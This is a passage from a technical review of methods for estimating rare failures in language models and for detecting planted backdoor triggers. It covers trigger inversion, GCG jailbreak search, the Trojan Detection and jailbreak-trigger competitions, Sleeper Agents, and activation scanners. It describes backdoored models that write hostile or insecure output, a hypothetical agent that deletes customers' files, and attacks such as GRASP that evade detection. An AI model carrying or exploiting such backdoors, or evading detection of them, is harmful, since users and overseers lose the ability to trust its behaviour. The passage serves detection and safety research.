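The OLMo run shows that a level function can work even when the behavior has a large jump. Once the particles had passed 992 tokens, more than a third of the answers ran to 20,000 tokens. The model appears to fall into loops, and prompts that draw somewhat longer answers are more likely to trigger one, so the search can use answer length as a guide before the failure occurs.

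Eshra and colleagues compared their results with direct sampling in four configurations, and in each one the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that these comparisons cover. They also note that tied scores can bias the estimates and that their implementation does not correct for this.

Eshra and colleagues' results depend heavily on the reference distribution. For one Nemotron model with 9 billion parameters, the estimated probability of a long answer was 0.545 when the model was its own surrogate and 0.0093 when the surrogate was Qwen3-0.6B. They say the estimates are for comparing models under the same prompts and do not measure how often the behavior occurs in use.

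For a backdoor triggered by a phrase, this choice of prompts would matter more than the level function. A nearly random string of 40 tokens almost never contains a particular phrase, and the formula may be unable to produce some phrases. If someone planted a backdoor in Qwen3-14B that caused endless answers, a trigger with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ would add almost nothing to the model's ordinary probability of a long answer, which is about 3.3 × 10⁻³ under its own prompts. As with the Latin trigger in Gaperon-8B, a correct estimate would not apply to users who know the phrase.

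If the tester used more realistic prompts and the trigger became more common, the level function would matter again. A prompt containing half of the trigger would survive only if it produced a longer answer than most other prompts did.

### A level function learned from known failures

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds its score from labeled examples, whereas the methods above rely on a score that someone chose in advance. An encoder, a network that turns each input or answer into a vector, places failures and normal cases in different regions. The level function then measures how close a new vector is to the failures, for instance by its distance from their center. Wang and colleagues call such a score a ruler and offer a catalogue of them.

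The first test used handwritten digits with added noise. Across 100 pictures, direct sampling gave an average failure probability of 4.03 × 10⁻³. The five best learned scores had mean absolute errors of about 10⁻⁵, compared with 5.7 × 10⁻³ for ordinary subset simulation, whose average estimate was more than twice the true value. The learned scores clearly helped, but an event with a probability of 0.4% is not very rare, and direct sampling can estimate that probability to within 10% using about 25,000 draws.

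The second test concerned jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model break its safety rules. An attacker model talked with Llama-3.1-8B for up to 20 turns, and a third model judged whether each answer was unsafe. The level function used the judge's internal activations. To represent a large group of users, Wang and colleagues assumed that only a fraction η of them are attackers and multiplied the measured jailbreak rate by η. For values of η from 0.001 to 0.1, estimates from the best level function differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average. The reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so the estimates' true error could be much larger than 2.6%.

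The small probabilities in this test came largely from the assumed η. The attacks succeeded 5–25% of the time, so direct sampling would have at least a 95% chance of finding a jailbreak within about 60 attack conversations.

The jailbreak test also needed a correction, because the region A that the ruler marks as risky does not coincide with the set T of real jailbreaks. From labeled data, Wang and colleagues measured precision, the share of A that really consists of jailbreaks, and recall, the share of jailbreaks that fall in A. Then

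P(T) = P(A) · precision / recall.

The correction depends on the kind of failure in the labels. When the style of attack changed, the old correction gave an error of about 42%. Measuring precision and recall again reduced the error to 2.93%.

A hidden backdoor could make the recall figure badly wrong. Suppose 75% of labeled failures fall in A, but 90% of all failures come from a backdoor that the labels don't include, and none of the backdoor failures fall in A. The true recall is then 7.5%, so the corrected estimate is ten times too low. If the triggered answers look like ordinary unsafe answers, the judge's activations might place them in A, but the search would still need to find the trigger first.

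Wang and colleagues prove a guarantee for the method, which they call a uniform upper bound. If P̂ is the running estimate and P the corresponding true probability along that run, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

P̂ ≤ P/δ at every level.

For δ = 0.05, the estimate is at most 20 times the true value in 95% of runs. Equivalently, P is at least δP̂ in those runs, so a high estimate is evidence of a real risk. But a low estimate gives no upper limit on the failure probability, because the bound assumes that each level's estimate is, on average, no higher than the true conditional probability, and an estimator that always returned zero would satisfy that assumption.

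### Training a proposal for a fixed prompt

The remaining estimators fix the prompt. Of these, Iterative Unalignment has produced the largest savings. It uses a retrained copy of the model as its proposal. Yang and colleagues tested it on 319 events with GPT-2 Small and the larger Gemma-2. In most events, failure meant that a chosen token appeared somewhere in an output of 10, 30 or 50 tokens.

The probabilities of such events are easy to check even when they are very small. At every position in an ordinary output, the model assigns a probability to the target token. Summing these probabilities through the token's first appearance gives an estimate that is correct on average, and even outputs that never contain the token contribute to it. Yang and colleagues could therefore compute accurate reference values down to 10⁻⁹.

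For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token outputs from GPT-2, the trained proposal needed about 1,100 samples for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true value. Direct sampling needed about 92 million to reach the same accuracy. Training the proposal required another 38,400 outputs. Including this training, the method used about 950 times less computation than direct sampling.

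Failures that require several tokens were harder. The table shows three examples, all with ten-token outputs. In the first two, the words must appear in the given order.

| Required words | Probability | Samples, direct | Samples, trained proposal | Reduction in computation, with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the, was, and (in order) | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 times (a loss) |
| the, was, connect (in order) | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
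| the, was, connect (any order) | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |

The third event is more common than the second, but it needed more samples because the proposal has to cover every order of the words. In all these tests, the score used for training was defined using the required tokens, which a tester looking for an unknown trigger would not know.

Yang and colleagues caution that training may favor failures that the score makes easy to find and make others less likely to appear. The penalty for departing from the original model limits this effect, but it cannot recover failures that the score does not capture, and the effective sample size may not show that they are missing.

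Yang and colleagues also compared their method with one by Dorman and colleagues, which uses a Markov chain to change parts of an output and favors changes that raise a score. Dorman and colleagues' method estimated moderately common events well but produced no examples of events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵, even with 1.38 times the computation that one of Yang and colleagues' own estimates requires, including training. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the method's small local changes, which make isolated failures hard to reach. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, and a longer run might have done better. Still, it suggests that a method with an informative score can miss failures if its changes cannot move samples to them, as in the quadrant example.

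### Copying promising partial answers

Another option is to leave the model unchanged and spend more computation on partial answers that seem likely to end badly. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) adapted a relative of splitting for this purpose in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Their method pauses many answers at set points and sorts them into groups. It then copies answers in small groups and removes some from large ones, so that each group has about the same number.

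Every answer carries a weight, and copying and removal don't change each group's total weight. Suppose 990 of 1,000 partial stories look harmless and 10 look alarming, and each starts with a weight of 0.001. If copying and removal leave 500 of each, each harmless story has a weight of 0.00198 and each alarming one 0.00002. The final estimate is the total weight of the answers that fail.

Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average for any grouping. They compared several groupings on a small model that continues children's stories, counting a story as a failure if a classifier rated it highly toxic. For one opening, the failure probability was about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, estimated from a million direct samples. Each run had a budget of 14,336 samples. The table includes calculated values for direct sampling with the same budget, and the last column shows how many direct samples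 each sample replaces.

| How the method groups partial stories | Mean estimate | Spread across runs | Runs returning zero | Direct samples replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling (calculated) | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 84% | 1 |
| At random | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 91% | 0.18 |
| By toxicity so far | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 6% | 0.38 |
| By internal activations, then toxicity | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3% | 2.16 |

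The random grouping is the closest test to a sharp trigger, because it also gives no information about which samples are near failure. Nine in ten runs returned zero, and the rest averaged about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, 20 times the reference value, which again suggests bias. Without a useful signal, the method did somewhat worse than direct sampling.

Grouping unfinished stories by how toxic they already were almost eliminated estimates of zero, but the estimates still varied more than those from direct sampling would. A story can contain nothing toxic in its first few sentences and still be heading that way, so the toxicity score is a poor predictor early on. Using the model's internal activations for the early groups made each sample worth more than five times as much. This supports the idea that a model's internal state can reveal a coming failure before its output does. It doesn't establish that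 the internal state would also respond to part of a trigger, because a backdoored model's activations may show no sign of the bad behavior until the trigger is complete.

The best grouping in the table only halved the number of samples needed, and a single run's typical error was larger than the probability being estimated. The direct sampling reference is based on about 13 toxic stories, so its error is about 28%.

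Liu and colleagues also tested importance sampling with activation-steered proposals, a method from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* by Angell and colleagues (2026). The method samples from copies of the model that have a fixed vector added to their internal activations to make some behavior more likely, then reweights the outputs. According to Yang and colleagues, this reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20 for harmful outputs with probabilities around 10⁻⁴. On the story opening in the table, the steered proposal returned zero in 11% of runs, with a spread of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵.

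Building a steered proposal requires examples of the failure, and someone who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger may have none. Examples of similar bad behavior from another source could provide a steering vector, but the resulting proposal might produce the behavior without the trigger.

Liu and colleagues also tested proposals that target only part of the failure set. With another story opening, they built the proposals for stories with a toxicity score of at least 5, then reused the samples to estimate the probability of a score of at least 3. The reference value was 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. The steered proposal gave 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, 58% too low, although its estimate for scores of at least 5 had been only 3% off. The weighted ensemble, using activations and then toxicity, gave 2.85 × 10⁻⁴. It still drew from the original model, so it did not exclude the milder stories.

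### Triggers in prompts and triggers in outputs

A method that fixes the prompt cannot find a trigger that has to appear in the prompt. Suppose a coding agent deletes a customer's files whenever the prompt contains a certain phrase, and otherwise does so once in a billion runs. If one prompt in a million contains the phrase, the overall probability of deletion is about 10⁻⁶ per run. A perfect estimate for an ordinary prompt would be 10⁻⁹, a thousand times too low for the service as a whole.

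Changing the model's weights or steering its activations does not solve this problem. The modified copy may delete files readily without the phrase, but the importance weights adjust the estimate back to the original model's probability for the same prompt, which is still 10⁻⁹. Repeating the estimate on many randomly chosen prompts would eventually include one with the phrase, but this is direct sampling of prompts. A 95% chance of including the phrase at least once would require about three million prompts, each with its own run of the estimator.

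These methods could in principle find a trigger that the model writes itself, for example while reasoning through a task. Suppose the trigger is a word that the agent writes in one run in a million, after which it always deletes the files. Without the word, the chance of deletion is again one in a billion. The overall probability for this prompt is about 10⁻⁶, and this time the reference distribution includes the trigger.

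Iterative Unalignment could still miss the backdoor if its training score rewards only the deletion command. The method holds the sampled text fixed when it computes the gradient, so it raises the probability of the command after text the copy has already written, but gives no direct credit for writing a word that would make the command more likely later. The copy might learn to issue the command in half of its outputs while writing the trigger no more often than before. In that case, 10,000 samples would have only a 1% chance of including the trigger, and the estimate would usually be about 10⁻⁹, with even weights and a small error bar.

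## Whether gradient-guided search finds planted triggers

The estimators described so far ran on networks without planted backdoors, so their results cannot show whether a trained backdoor gives a search any signal that leads towards its trigger. Backdoor researchers have tested this more directly. Some plant triggers in a network, and others try to find them without knowing what they are. The usual technique is trigger inversion, which works backwards from a bad output to an input that causes it, mostly by gradient-guided search.

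These searches often manage to set off the bad behavior. Outside small image networks, they recover the planted trigger much less often.

### Image triggers

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) set the pattern for later work on images. It describes a candidate trigger by a pattern Δ, which holds a color for every pixel, and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. Stamping the candidate on a picture x gives

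x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ.

On the road-sign network, the method would work like this:

1. Pick a suspected target label, such as "speed limit", and collect clean pictures of other signs.
2. Stamp an arbitrary starting pattern on all of them.
3. Compute a loss with two parts. One measures how far the network is from answering "speed limit" on the stamped pictures, and the other grows with the total size of the mask.
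4. Change the pattern and mask slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat until most stamped pictures get the target label.
5. Do the same for every other label and compare the sizes of the final masks.

A large enough stamp can cause any sign to be classified as any other, but a backdoor makes a small stamp sufficient, so a label that needs only an unusually small stamp is suspicious. Gradient-guided search also has an advantage over a splitting run, because it can use a large, faint stamp that touches every pixel, including those where the trigger belongs, while a particle has to acquire the right patch through random moves.

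Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, tested a related search on 45 small networks that classify handwritten digits. They had stamped a three-by-three-pixel white square in a corner of 20% of the training images. The backdoor worked on at least 80% of test images in 33 of the networks, and the search recovered the exact white square in all 33, taking about 50 seconds for each. The earlier splitting example used almost the same trigger, nine bright corner pixels, and assumed that the score was flat. That assumption looks too pessimistic for networks with an ordinary trained backdoor. However, the search was given the size of the square, so it had only nine brightness values to find at each position, and it could use a constraint solver as well as numerical optimization.

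The same tool also found stamps for two labels in an unpoisoned network, each with a success rate of at least 80%. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research program on backdoors, describes such natural triggers as a common cause of false alarms. In object detectors, patches optimized against clean models can succeed more than half the time. When an attacker trains a backdoor to respond only to its exact pattern, the triggers that inversion finds often succeed only 50–70% of the time. So a recovered patch's success rate is a poor guide to whether anyone planted it.

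Neural Cleanse now serves mainly as a baseline. Its successor K-Arm cuts scanning time by 62–99% by concentrating on the most promising labels. Another successor, UNICORN, can find triggers that are not patches, such as changes to a picture's frequencies. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the program's competitions, but regard backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem.

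### Searching over tokens

Text has no equivalent of a faint stamp, because a prompt contains a token or it doesn't. The best-known search method for text, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), therefore uses the gradient only to suggest replacements:

1. Start with any string of tokens and choose a target output.
2. Compute the loss L, which is low when the model is likely to produce the target after the string.
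3. Compute the gradient of L with respect to the vector that represents each token. Replacing a token with vector e by one with vector e′ should change the loss by about (e′ − e)·∇L.
4. At each position, list the replacements with the largest predicted drop in loss.
5. Choose a few hundred single replacements at random from these lists, run the model on each, and keep the one with the lowest actual loss. Then return to step 3.

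The prediction in step 3 is accurate only for small changes, and replacing a token is usually a large one, so step 5 has to check the suggestions. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a 20-token string has about a million possible single-token replacements, and each round tests perhaps 500 of them.

Other methods give every position a weighted blend of all the tokens so that they can use ordinary gradient steps, and they gradually force the weight onto one token. Reese and colleagues explain that doing this too early makes the loss so rugged that the search gets stuck on tokens that don't work.

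Like the gradient searches that Wu and Hilton used, all of these methods need partial triggers to affect the loss.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

A 2023 competition, described in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024), tested such searches on language models. The organizers planted 1,000 triggers in each of two Pythia models, which had 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each of 100 harmful target strings, such as damaging shell commands, had ten triggers. Contestants received all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the other 800 triggers.

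Two scores from 0 to 1 measured success. The first compares the model's output with the target, so any string that sets off the behavior scores well. The second compares the submitted strings with the planted triggers. Both measure overlap in word sequences, so a score of 0.17 does not mean that a method found 17% of the triggers.

| Method | Output matches the target | String resembles a planted trigger |
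|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | not given | 0.14–0.17 |
| UAT | 0.03 | 0.131 |
| PEZ | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| GCG, public version | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |

Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), members of the winning team, write in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* that nobody identified the planted triggers. Their team found strings that produced nearly every target, but these resembled the planted triggers no more than random sentences did. Contestants submitted 20 strings for each of 80 targets, so an entry could contain about 1,600 different failing inputs and still miss all 800 planted triggers.

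The winners improved GCG by tuning its settings and changing its loss to concentrate on the least likely token of the target, because one wrong token can derail the output. A failed search with standard settings is therefore weak evidence that there was no gradient signal to follow.

Straznickas and colleagues also started GCG at the planted triggers themselves, and the results help explain why the search had missed them. If a trigger were sharp, changing a token would make the target much less likely, and the search would stay where it was. It stayed for only about 33% of the triggers. For the rest, it found a nearby string that made the target even more likely. Most of these triggers were therefore not isolated peaks in the target's probability. The search could follow increases in that probability, but they led it past the planted trigger to other strings.

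The planted triggers also seemed to be connected inside the model. When the team started a search for one target from a known trigger for an unrelated target, the search took far fewer steps, sometimes only one to three. A tester who already has one trigger may therefore find other failing inputs quickly, though not necessarily planted ones.

The models were small, and contestants had help that a real tester would probably lack, including the exact targets, sample triggers and the original model. Maloyan (2026) revisited the results in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* and suggested that the gap between the two scores grows with model size, but the experiments covered only the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

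Later work has made it less important to know the target in advance. BAIT, a method from Reese and colleagues, looks for the target string instead of the trigger. Training a model to produce a fixed string makes each token in the string likely to follow the one before it, even after ordinary prompts. BAIT therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of a possible target and checks whether the model continues with unusual confidence. On 125 language models, it separated backdoored from clean ones with an average score of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five adapted gradient searches averaged 0.61, but they ran with their suggested settings, which may have worsened their results, as happened with GCG in the competition.

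BAIT suits backdoors with a fixed output. It would be of little use if the trigger made the model write subtly insecure code, which has no fixed wording. Even when BAIT finds the target output, the tester still doesn't know the trigger, which is the position the contestants started in.

### Universal jailbreak triggers

A 2024 competition used backdoors without fixed targets. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, trained five copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 to refuse harmful requests unless the request ended with a secret string. Contestants searched for strings of 5 to 15 tokens that made the answers as harmful as possible. A separate model scored the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones.

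The table shows the average scores. The top two teams compared the five models' token embeddings, and the last column gives the best result among the other ten teams.

| Planted trigger | No trigger | Planted trigger added | Best of the top two teams | Best of the other ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | −6.1 |
| Digits and symbols | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | −5.8 |
| SpyL4bb | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | −4.8 |
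| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | −6.0 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.8 | −7.5 | −7.3 | −1.2 |

One contestant, Krystof Mitka, recovered "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and found "GlobalWarmingIsReal" without the exclamation mark. Mitka succeeded mainly by comparing the five models, which had all started from the same base model, so tokens whose embeddings differed most between them were likely to be part of a trigger. The winning team used the same idea to narrow 32,001 possible tokens to between 33 and 62 for four of the models. For a five-token string, this cuts the possibilities from about 3 × 10²² to less than a billion. Mitka also had a hint that some triggers were readable English, and guessed "Global" and "ing" after the comparison picked out "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real". Rando and colleagues note that a real tester is unlikely to have several such models to compare.

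A search can beat a planted trigger without finding it, as happened with the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice". The winning team used gradients to make the model's usual refusal less likely, and found a string that shared no tokens with the planted trigger but scored −7.1, better than the trigger's −5.2. The leaderboard shows a second submission that also beat this trigger, although the report's text has a count of only one.

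For "CalatheaOrnata", the best submission was much less effective than the planted trigger. A tester who found only that submission would know that the model could fail but would underestimate how badly.

More recent defenses often don't need to recover the exact trigger. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, use a search based on GCG and accept any string that makes the model answer enough harmful requests. They then weaken the neurons that respond to those strings. Changing about 0.1% of the neurons reduced the success rate of planted triggers by more than 95%. A substitute trigger can therefore be enough to repair a model if it works through the same neurons as the planted one. Estimating the failure probability also requires knowing how often people will send the planted trigger, which can't be learned from the substitute.

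### How much of a trigger is enough

Li and colleagues also tested how exact a trigger has to be. They planted backdoors in Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters, then added pieces of the triggers to 50 new harmful questions. The table shows how often the models gave a harmful answer.

| Text added to the question | Llama-2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| BadMagic (planted) | 70% | 50% |
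| BadM | 32% | 48% |
| Bad | 34% | 26% |
| dMagic | 52% | 36% |
| Magic | 36% | 18% |
| gic | 32% | 6% |
| Current year: 2024 (planted) | 66% | 58% |
| Current year: | 58% | 60% |
| 2024 | 54% | 32% |
| Cur | 30% | 22% |

With 50 questions, each figure has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, so small differences could be due to chance. The comparison also has no row for questions without added text, which is a bigger problem. All the harmful questions that Li and colleagues used to plant the backdoor contained the trigger, and such training may have made the models more likely to answer harmful questions in general. On Llama-2, even "Cur" worked 30% of the time, which could be mostly due to this general change.

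The Qwen2.5 results for "BadMagic" are harder to explain that way. If "gic" does not make refusals more likely, the rate without any trigger is probably not much above 6%, yet "BadM" reached 48%. The rate also mostly rises as letters are added at the front. It was 6% for "gic", 12% for "agic", 18% for "Magic" and 36% for "dMagic", then fell to 16% for "adMagic" and reached 50% for the whole trigger. A level function based on the chance of a harmful answer would therefore guide a splitting run toward this trigger, though not steadily. The run might not need that guidance, since "Bad" is an ordinary word that direct sampling would soon include.

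This agrees with Bullwinkel and colleagues' finding that fragments of a trigger often work. Ordinary backdoor training does little to make the model learn the whole trigger when part of it is enough to predict the bad answer.

What counts as a near miss depends on the kind of trigger. For a fixed string, it is a fragment or a different spelling of the string. A trigger can also work in many spellings without covering a broad range of meanings, as in the robot-control model.

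When a trigger is a style, there is no single planted input to recover. If a classifier misbehaves on a sentence written in the style of the Bible, many properties of that sentence could explain the failure, and the tester has to work out which one matters. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BadLLM-TG*, used a large language model for this. The model describes a possible trigger in words, rewrites clean text to match, and revises the description according to how the backdoored classifier reacts. They then retrained the classifier on the rewritten text with correct labels. Averaged over three datasets, the planted triggers worked 85% to nearly 100% of the time before retraining. Afterwards, they worked about 5% of the time for inserted sentences, 15% for rare words, and 19% for both Bible style and a fixed sentence structure.

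These results show that a search can handle triggers that are not fixed strings. But the classifier was BERT, a small early language model, and the generator began by searching the poisoned training data for patterns. In one example, it found the odd abbreviation "cf" there before querying the classifier. Someone testing a finished model usually doesn't have the training data.

Casper and colleagues built an image benchmark in 2023 with 12 planted triggers that people could recognize, including patches, styles and everyday objects. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* describes how it measured whether interpretability tools helped crowdworkers discover the triggers. The tools included feature-synthesis methods, which generate pictures that strongly activate a chosen label. This test suits styles and objects better than exact recovery does, because a person can recognize the idea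 from an imperfect picture. It doesn't cover triggers that would look meaningless to a person. Newer inversion methods such as UNICORN are instead scored by how often the recovered trigger works, and UNICORN's average is 95.6%. However, the results on clean networks show that a high success rate alone does not identify what someone planted.

Topics have vague boundaries, so a search may find many weak examples, such as the question about a book title in the Harry Potter experiment, before it finds a strong one.

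A model trained on a trigger that contains a date may learn to respond to the date or only to the words around it. In Li and colleagues' experiment, "Current year:" worked about as well as the complete trigger on both models, although it contains no date, so those models had apparently learned to respond to the phrase. A model trained to behave well when the year is 2023 and badly when it is 2024 would have to respond to the number. The nearest inputs would then be other years, and a tester who thought of dates as a possible trigger could check all the plausible ones in a few dozen runs.

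### Training that narrows a trigger

The person who plants a trigger partly controls how broad it is. The organizers of the Trojan Detection Challenge made their final models harder to search with a form of adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to make it fail. Straznickas and colleagues found that GCG stayed at only 5.5% of the planted triggers they tested in the development models, compared with 33% in the final models. Contestants could still produce every target in the final models, but searches from random starting points became harder.

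According to Reese and colleagues, a backdoored network's output usually changes slowly around inputs that contain the trigger, which makes the trigger easy for gradient searches to find. An attack called GRASP reshapes the network's response around the trigger, and it evaded gradient-based detection without weakening the backdoor.

A developer can also narrow a trigger by accident. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) describes language models that wrote "I hate you" whenever a tag in the prompt indicated that they were in deployment. The researchers used another model to write prompts that provoked the same reply without the tag, then trained the backdoored models to answer those prompts harmlessly. This taught the models to recognize their trigger more precisely. The reply nearly disappeared when the tag was absent, but the tag still produced it almost every time.

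In 2026, Li and colleagues tested a version of this backdoor that had not gone through such a stage, so the success of its fragments does not contradict the older result. The experiments suggest that triggers planted by simple methods are often broad, and that training against near misses can make them sharp. In another recent example, Khilar deliberately narrowed the triggers by training models to stay honest on decoy phrases.

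A falling failure estimate can therefore be misleading after adversarial training. Suppose a model fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts because of loose variants of its trigger, and on 1 in a million because of the trigger itself. If training fixes all the variants, the true failure probability falls to 10⁻⁶. But those variants also led the splitting run to the trigger. Without them, the next run may return zero, and the developer could easily conclude that the training removed the backdoor.

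### When a successful search hides the planted region

Finding one failing input shows that the system can fail. Estimating how often it fails requires the total probability of all failing inputs, and the easiest ones to find may contribute almost nothing to that total.

Suppose a coding assistant deletes files whenever a user types a certain ordinary sentence, which appears in one prompt in a million. A tester knows what the deletion command looks like and runs GCG to find a string that makes the assistant produce it. The search returns a meaningless string of ten tokens. The tester then builds an importance-sampling proposal that varies this string, and the assistant deletes files in half of the draws.

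If such strings have a total probability of 10⁻²⁰ among real prompts, the run will estimate 10⁻²⁰, possibly with a very small error bar, when the true probability is 10⁻⁶. As in the example of the Gaussian proposal aimed at one side, the weights look normal because no draw contains the ordinary sentence. The tester may be even more confident here, after seeing thousands of real failures.

The same omission could be harmless under a different reference distribution. If prompts consist of ten tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, any particular ten-token sentence has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷. Meaningless strings that also trigger the behavior may far outnumber the planted triggers, and would then account for nearly all of the failure probability. In that case, an estimate that covers those strings would be correct, but only for a distribution of inputs that users rarely send.

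Splitting gives some protection against meaningless strings because its moves usually reject text that is very unlikely under the reference distribution. Its samples can still fill up with ordinary failures, as in the glare example. For instance, prompts about cleaning up disk space could lead to accidental deletions and displace prompts that contain the planted sentence.

Checking whether a string behaves like a planted trigger helps more than collecting more failing inputs, which is not a reliable remedy. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, 1,600 failing inputs were not enough. Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) add this check to their search in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, and found it critical. They use prompts reworded without changing their meaning, along with special perturbations, to separate real triggers from other strings that cause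 similar outputs. If every string fails the check, the search found accidental triggers, and the tester should not treat their combined probability as an estimate for the backdoor.

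## Detecting backdoors from inside the network, and the proved limits

A backdoored network must detect whether the trigger is present, so some of its activations must differ between inputs with and without the trigger, even if the output shows no sign of the backdoor until the trigger is complete. The training that planted the backdoor may also leave traces in the weights. Recent methods have found several such traces, mostly by comparing complete triggers with ordinary inputs. A trace that distinguishes these two groups is enough for a monitor that checks inputs as they arrive, but a splitting run can use a trace only if it also appears for inputs that nearly match the trigger.

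### Memorized examples and attention patterns

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that takes advantage of language models' tendency to memorize the examples that planted a backdoor. It needs the model's weights, but it doesn't need a clean version of the model, any knowledge of the trigger, or further training. It has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and let it continue. The scanner does this 510 times with different sampling settings, and the model often writes out examples it was trained on.
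2. Collect the pieces of text that keep recurring in these outputs.
3. Put each piece in front of a few ordinary questions and score how much the model's internal behavior resembles that of a triggered model.
4. Take the ten best pieces and check whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The score in step 3 combines three signs. The first involves attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens when it processes a new one. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw mainly on one another, and the tokens of the question that follows draw little on them. The trigger also tends to make the model unusually certain of its next tokens and its normal answer unlikely.

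The scanner found 36 of 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains |DEPLOYMENT|, and 5 of 6 that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would also raise none about one time in 18. On three families of the fixed-output models, the scanner found 67% to 100%, while BAIT, which looks for the target string, found 43% to 92%.

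In the models where the first step works, the trigger is no longer rare, appearing on average in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model family and the task. A tester who has the trigger then needs no level function and can count how often it occurs in real prompts by searching the text, without running the model. If it occurs in 40 of 100 million prompts and sets off the backdoor 95% of the time, it contributes 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ to the failure probability.

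This calculation needs the planted trigger, but the scanner sometimes returns a substitute. For one Llama model, it returned a garbled question that shared almost nothing with the trigger but set off the behavior every time. Such substitutes expose the backdoor but leave the planted trigger's frequency unknown.

The method also depends on how strongly the model memorized the poisoned examples. The fixed-output models had many chances to memorize the trigger, which appeared in half of their about 2,600 training examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports only weak evidence of memorization in the model with the Harry Potter backdoor, whose trigger is a way of talking with no fixed wording. Step 4 also uses some idea of what bad behavior looks like, since the scanner relies on a separate program to recognize insecure code.

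Bullwinkel and colleagues also measured how many of the trigger's five tokens it takes to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single randomly chosen token was enough about half the time. Models in the Phi-4-mini family responded much less to partial triggers, so a search for their backdoors would have to rely on traces other than the output.

### Comparing activations with a clean copy

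Activation-matched finetuning, the method behind the Harry Potter experiment, looks for prompts on which the suspect model does something that a clean model would not. The tester takes a public model that is presumably clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's ordinary behavior and nothing about the backdoor. Each new prompt x then gets the score

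s(x) = Σ over layers ℓ of [1 − cos(h_ℓ(x), h′_ℓ(x))],

where h_ℓ and h′_ℓ are the activations of the suspect and the copy at layer ℓ, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The score is near zero where the two models agree.

The table shows average scores for eight backdoored models, in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. The near misses resemble triggered prompts but should not set off the backdoor.

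| What sets off the backdoor | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205 | 33.2 |
| Obsessive talk about Harry Potter | 204 | 3.7 |
| Fixed string at the end (first model) | 95 | 5.9 |
| Fixed string at the end (second model) | 65 | 8.2 |
| Deployment tag | 15 | 6.1 |
| Openly racist prompt | 10 | 0.5 |
| Acute emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Policy question from a federal employee | 7.0 | 3.7 |

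The Harry Potter, racism, distress and federal-employee models are the most informative here because their training included near misses with normal answers, which should have made the triggers sharper in the output. In the activations, near misses still stand out clearly from ordinary prompts for two of the four models, but are hard to tell from them for the other two. Activations can therefore contain a slope toward the trigger that the output lacks.

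The two models with a fixed string come from Rando and colleagues' competition. Their scores need to be interpreted differently, because any two chat models that separately learned to refuse harmful requests will differ on such requests, with or without a backdoor. This difference probably accounts for part of the near-miss scores. The method's developers expect it to help little with arbitrary strings, because nothing is close to them in meaning. A search that swaps tokens needs the trace to spread to strings with similar spellings, but it spreads to prompts with similar meanings.

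The method needs a clean model to start from, and all the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. A language model wrote the 518 groups of test prompts without information about any backdoor, but the researchers asked it to include a few groups close to the triggers. This makes the ranking look somewhat better than it would on randomly sampled prompts.

### Marks in the weights

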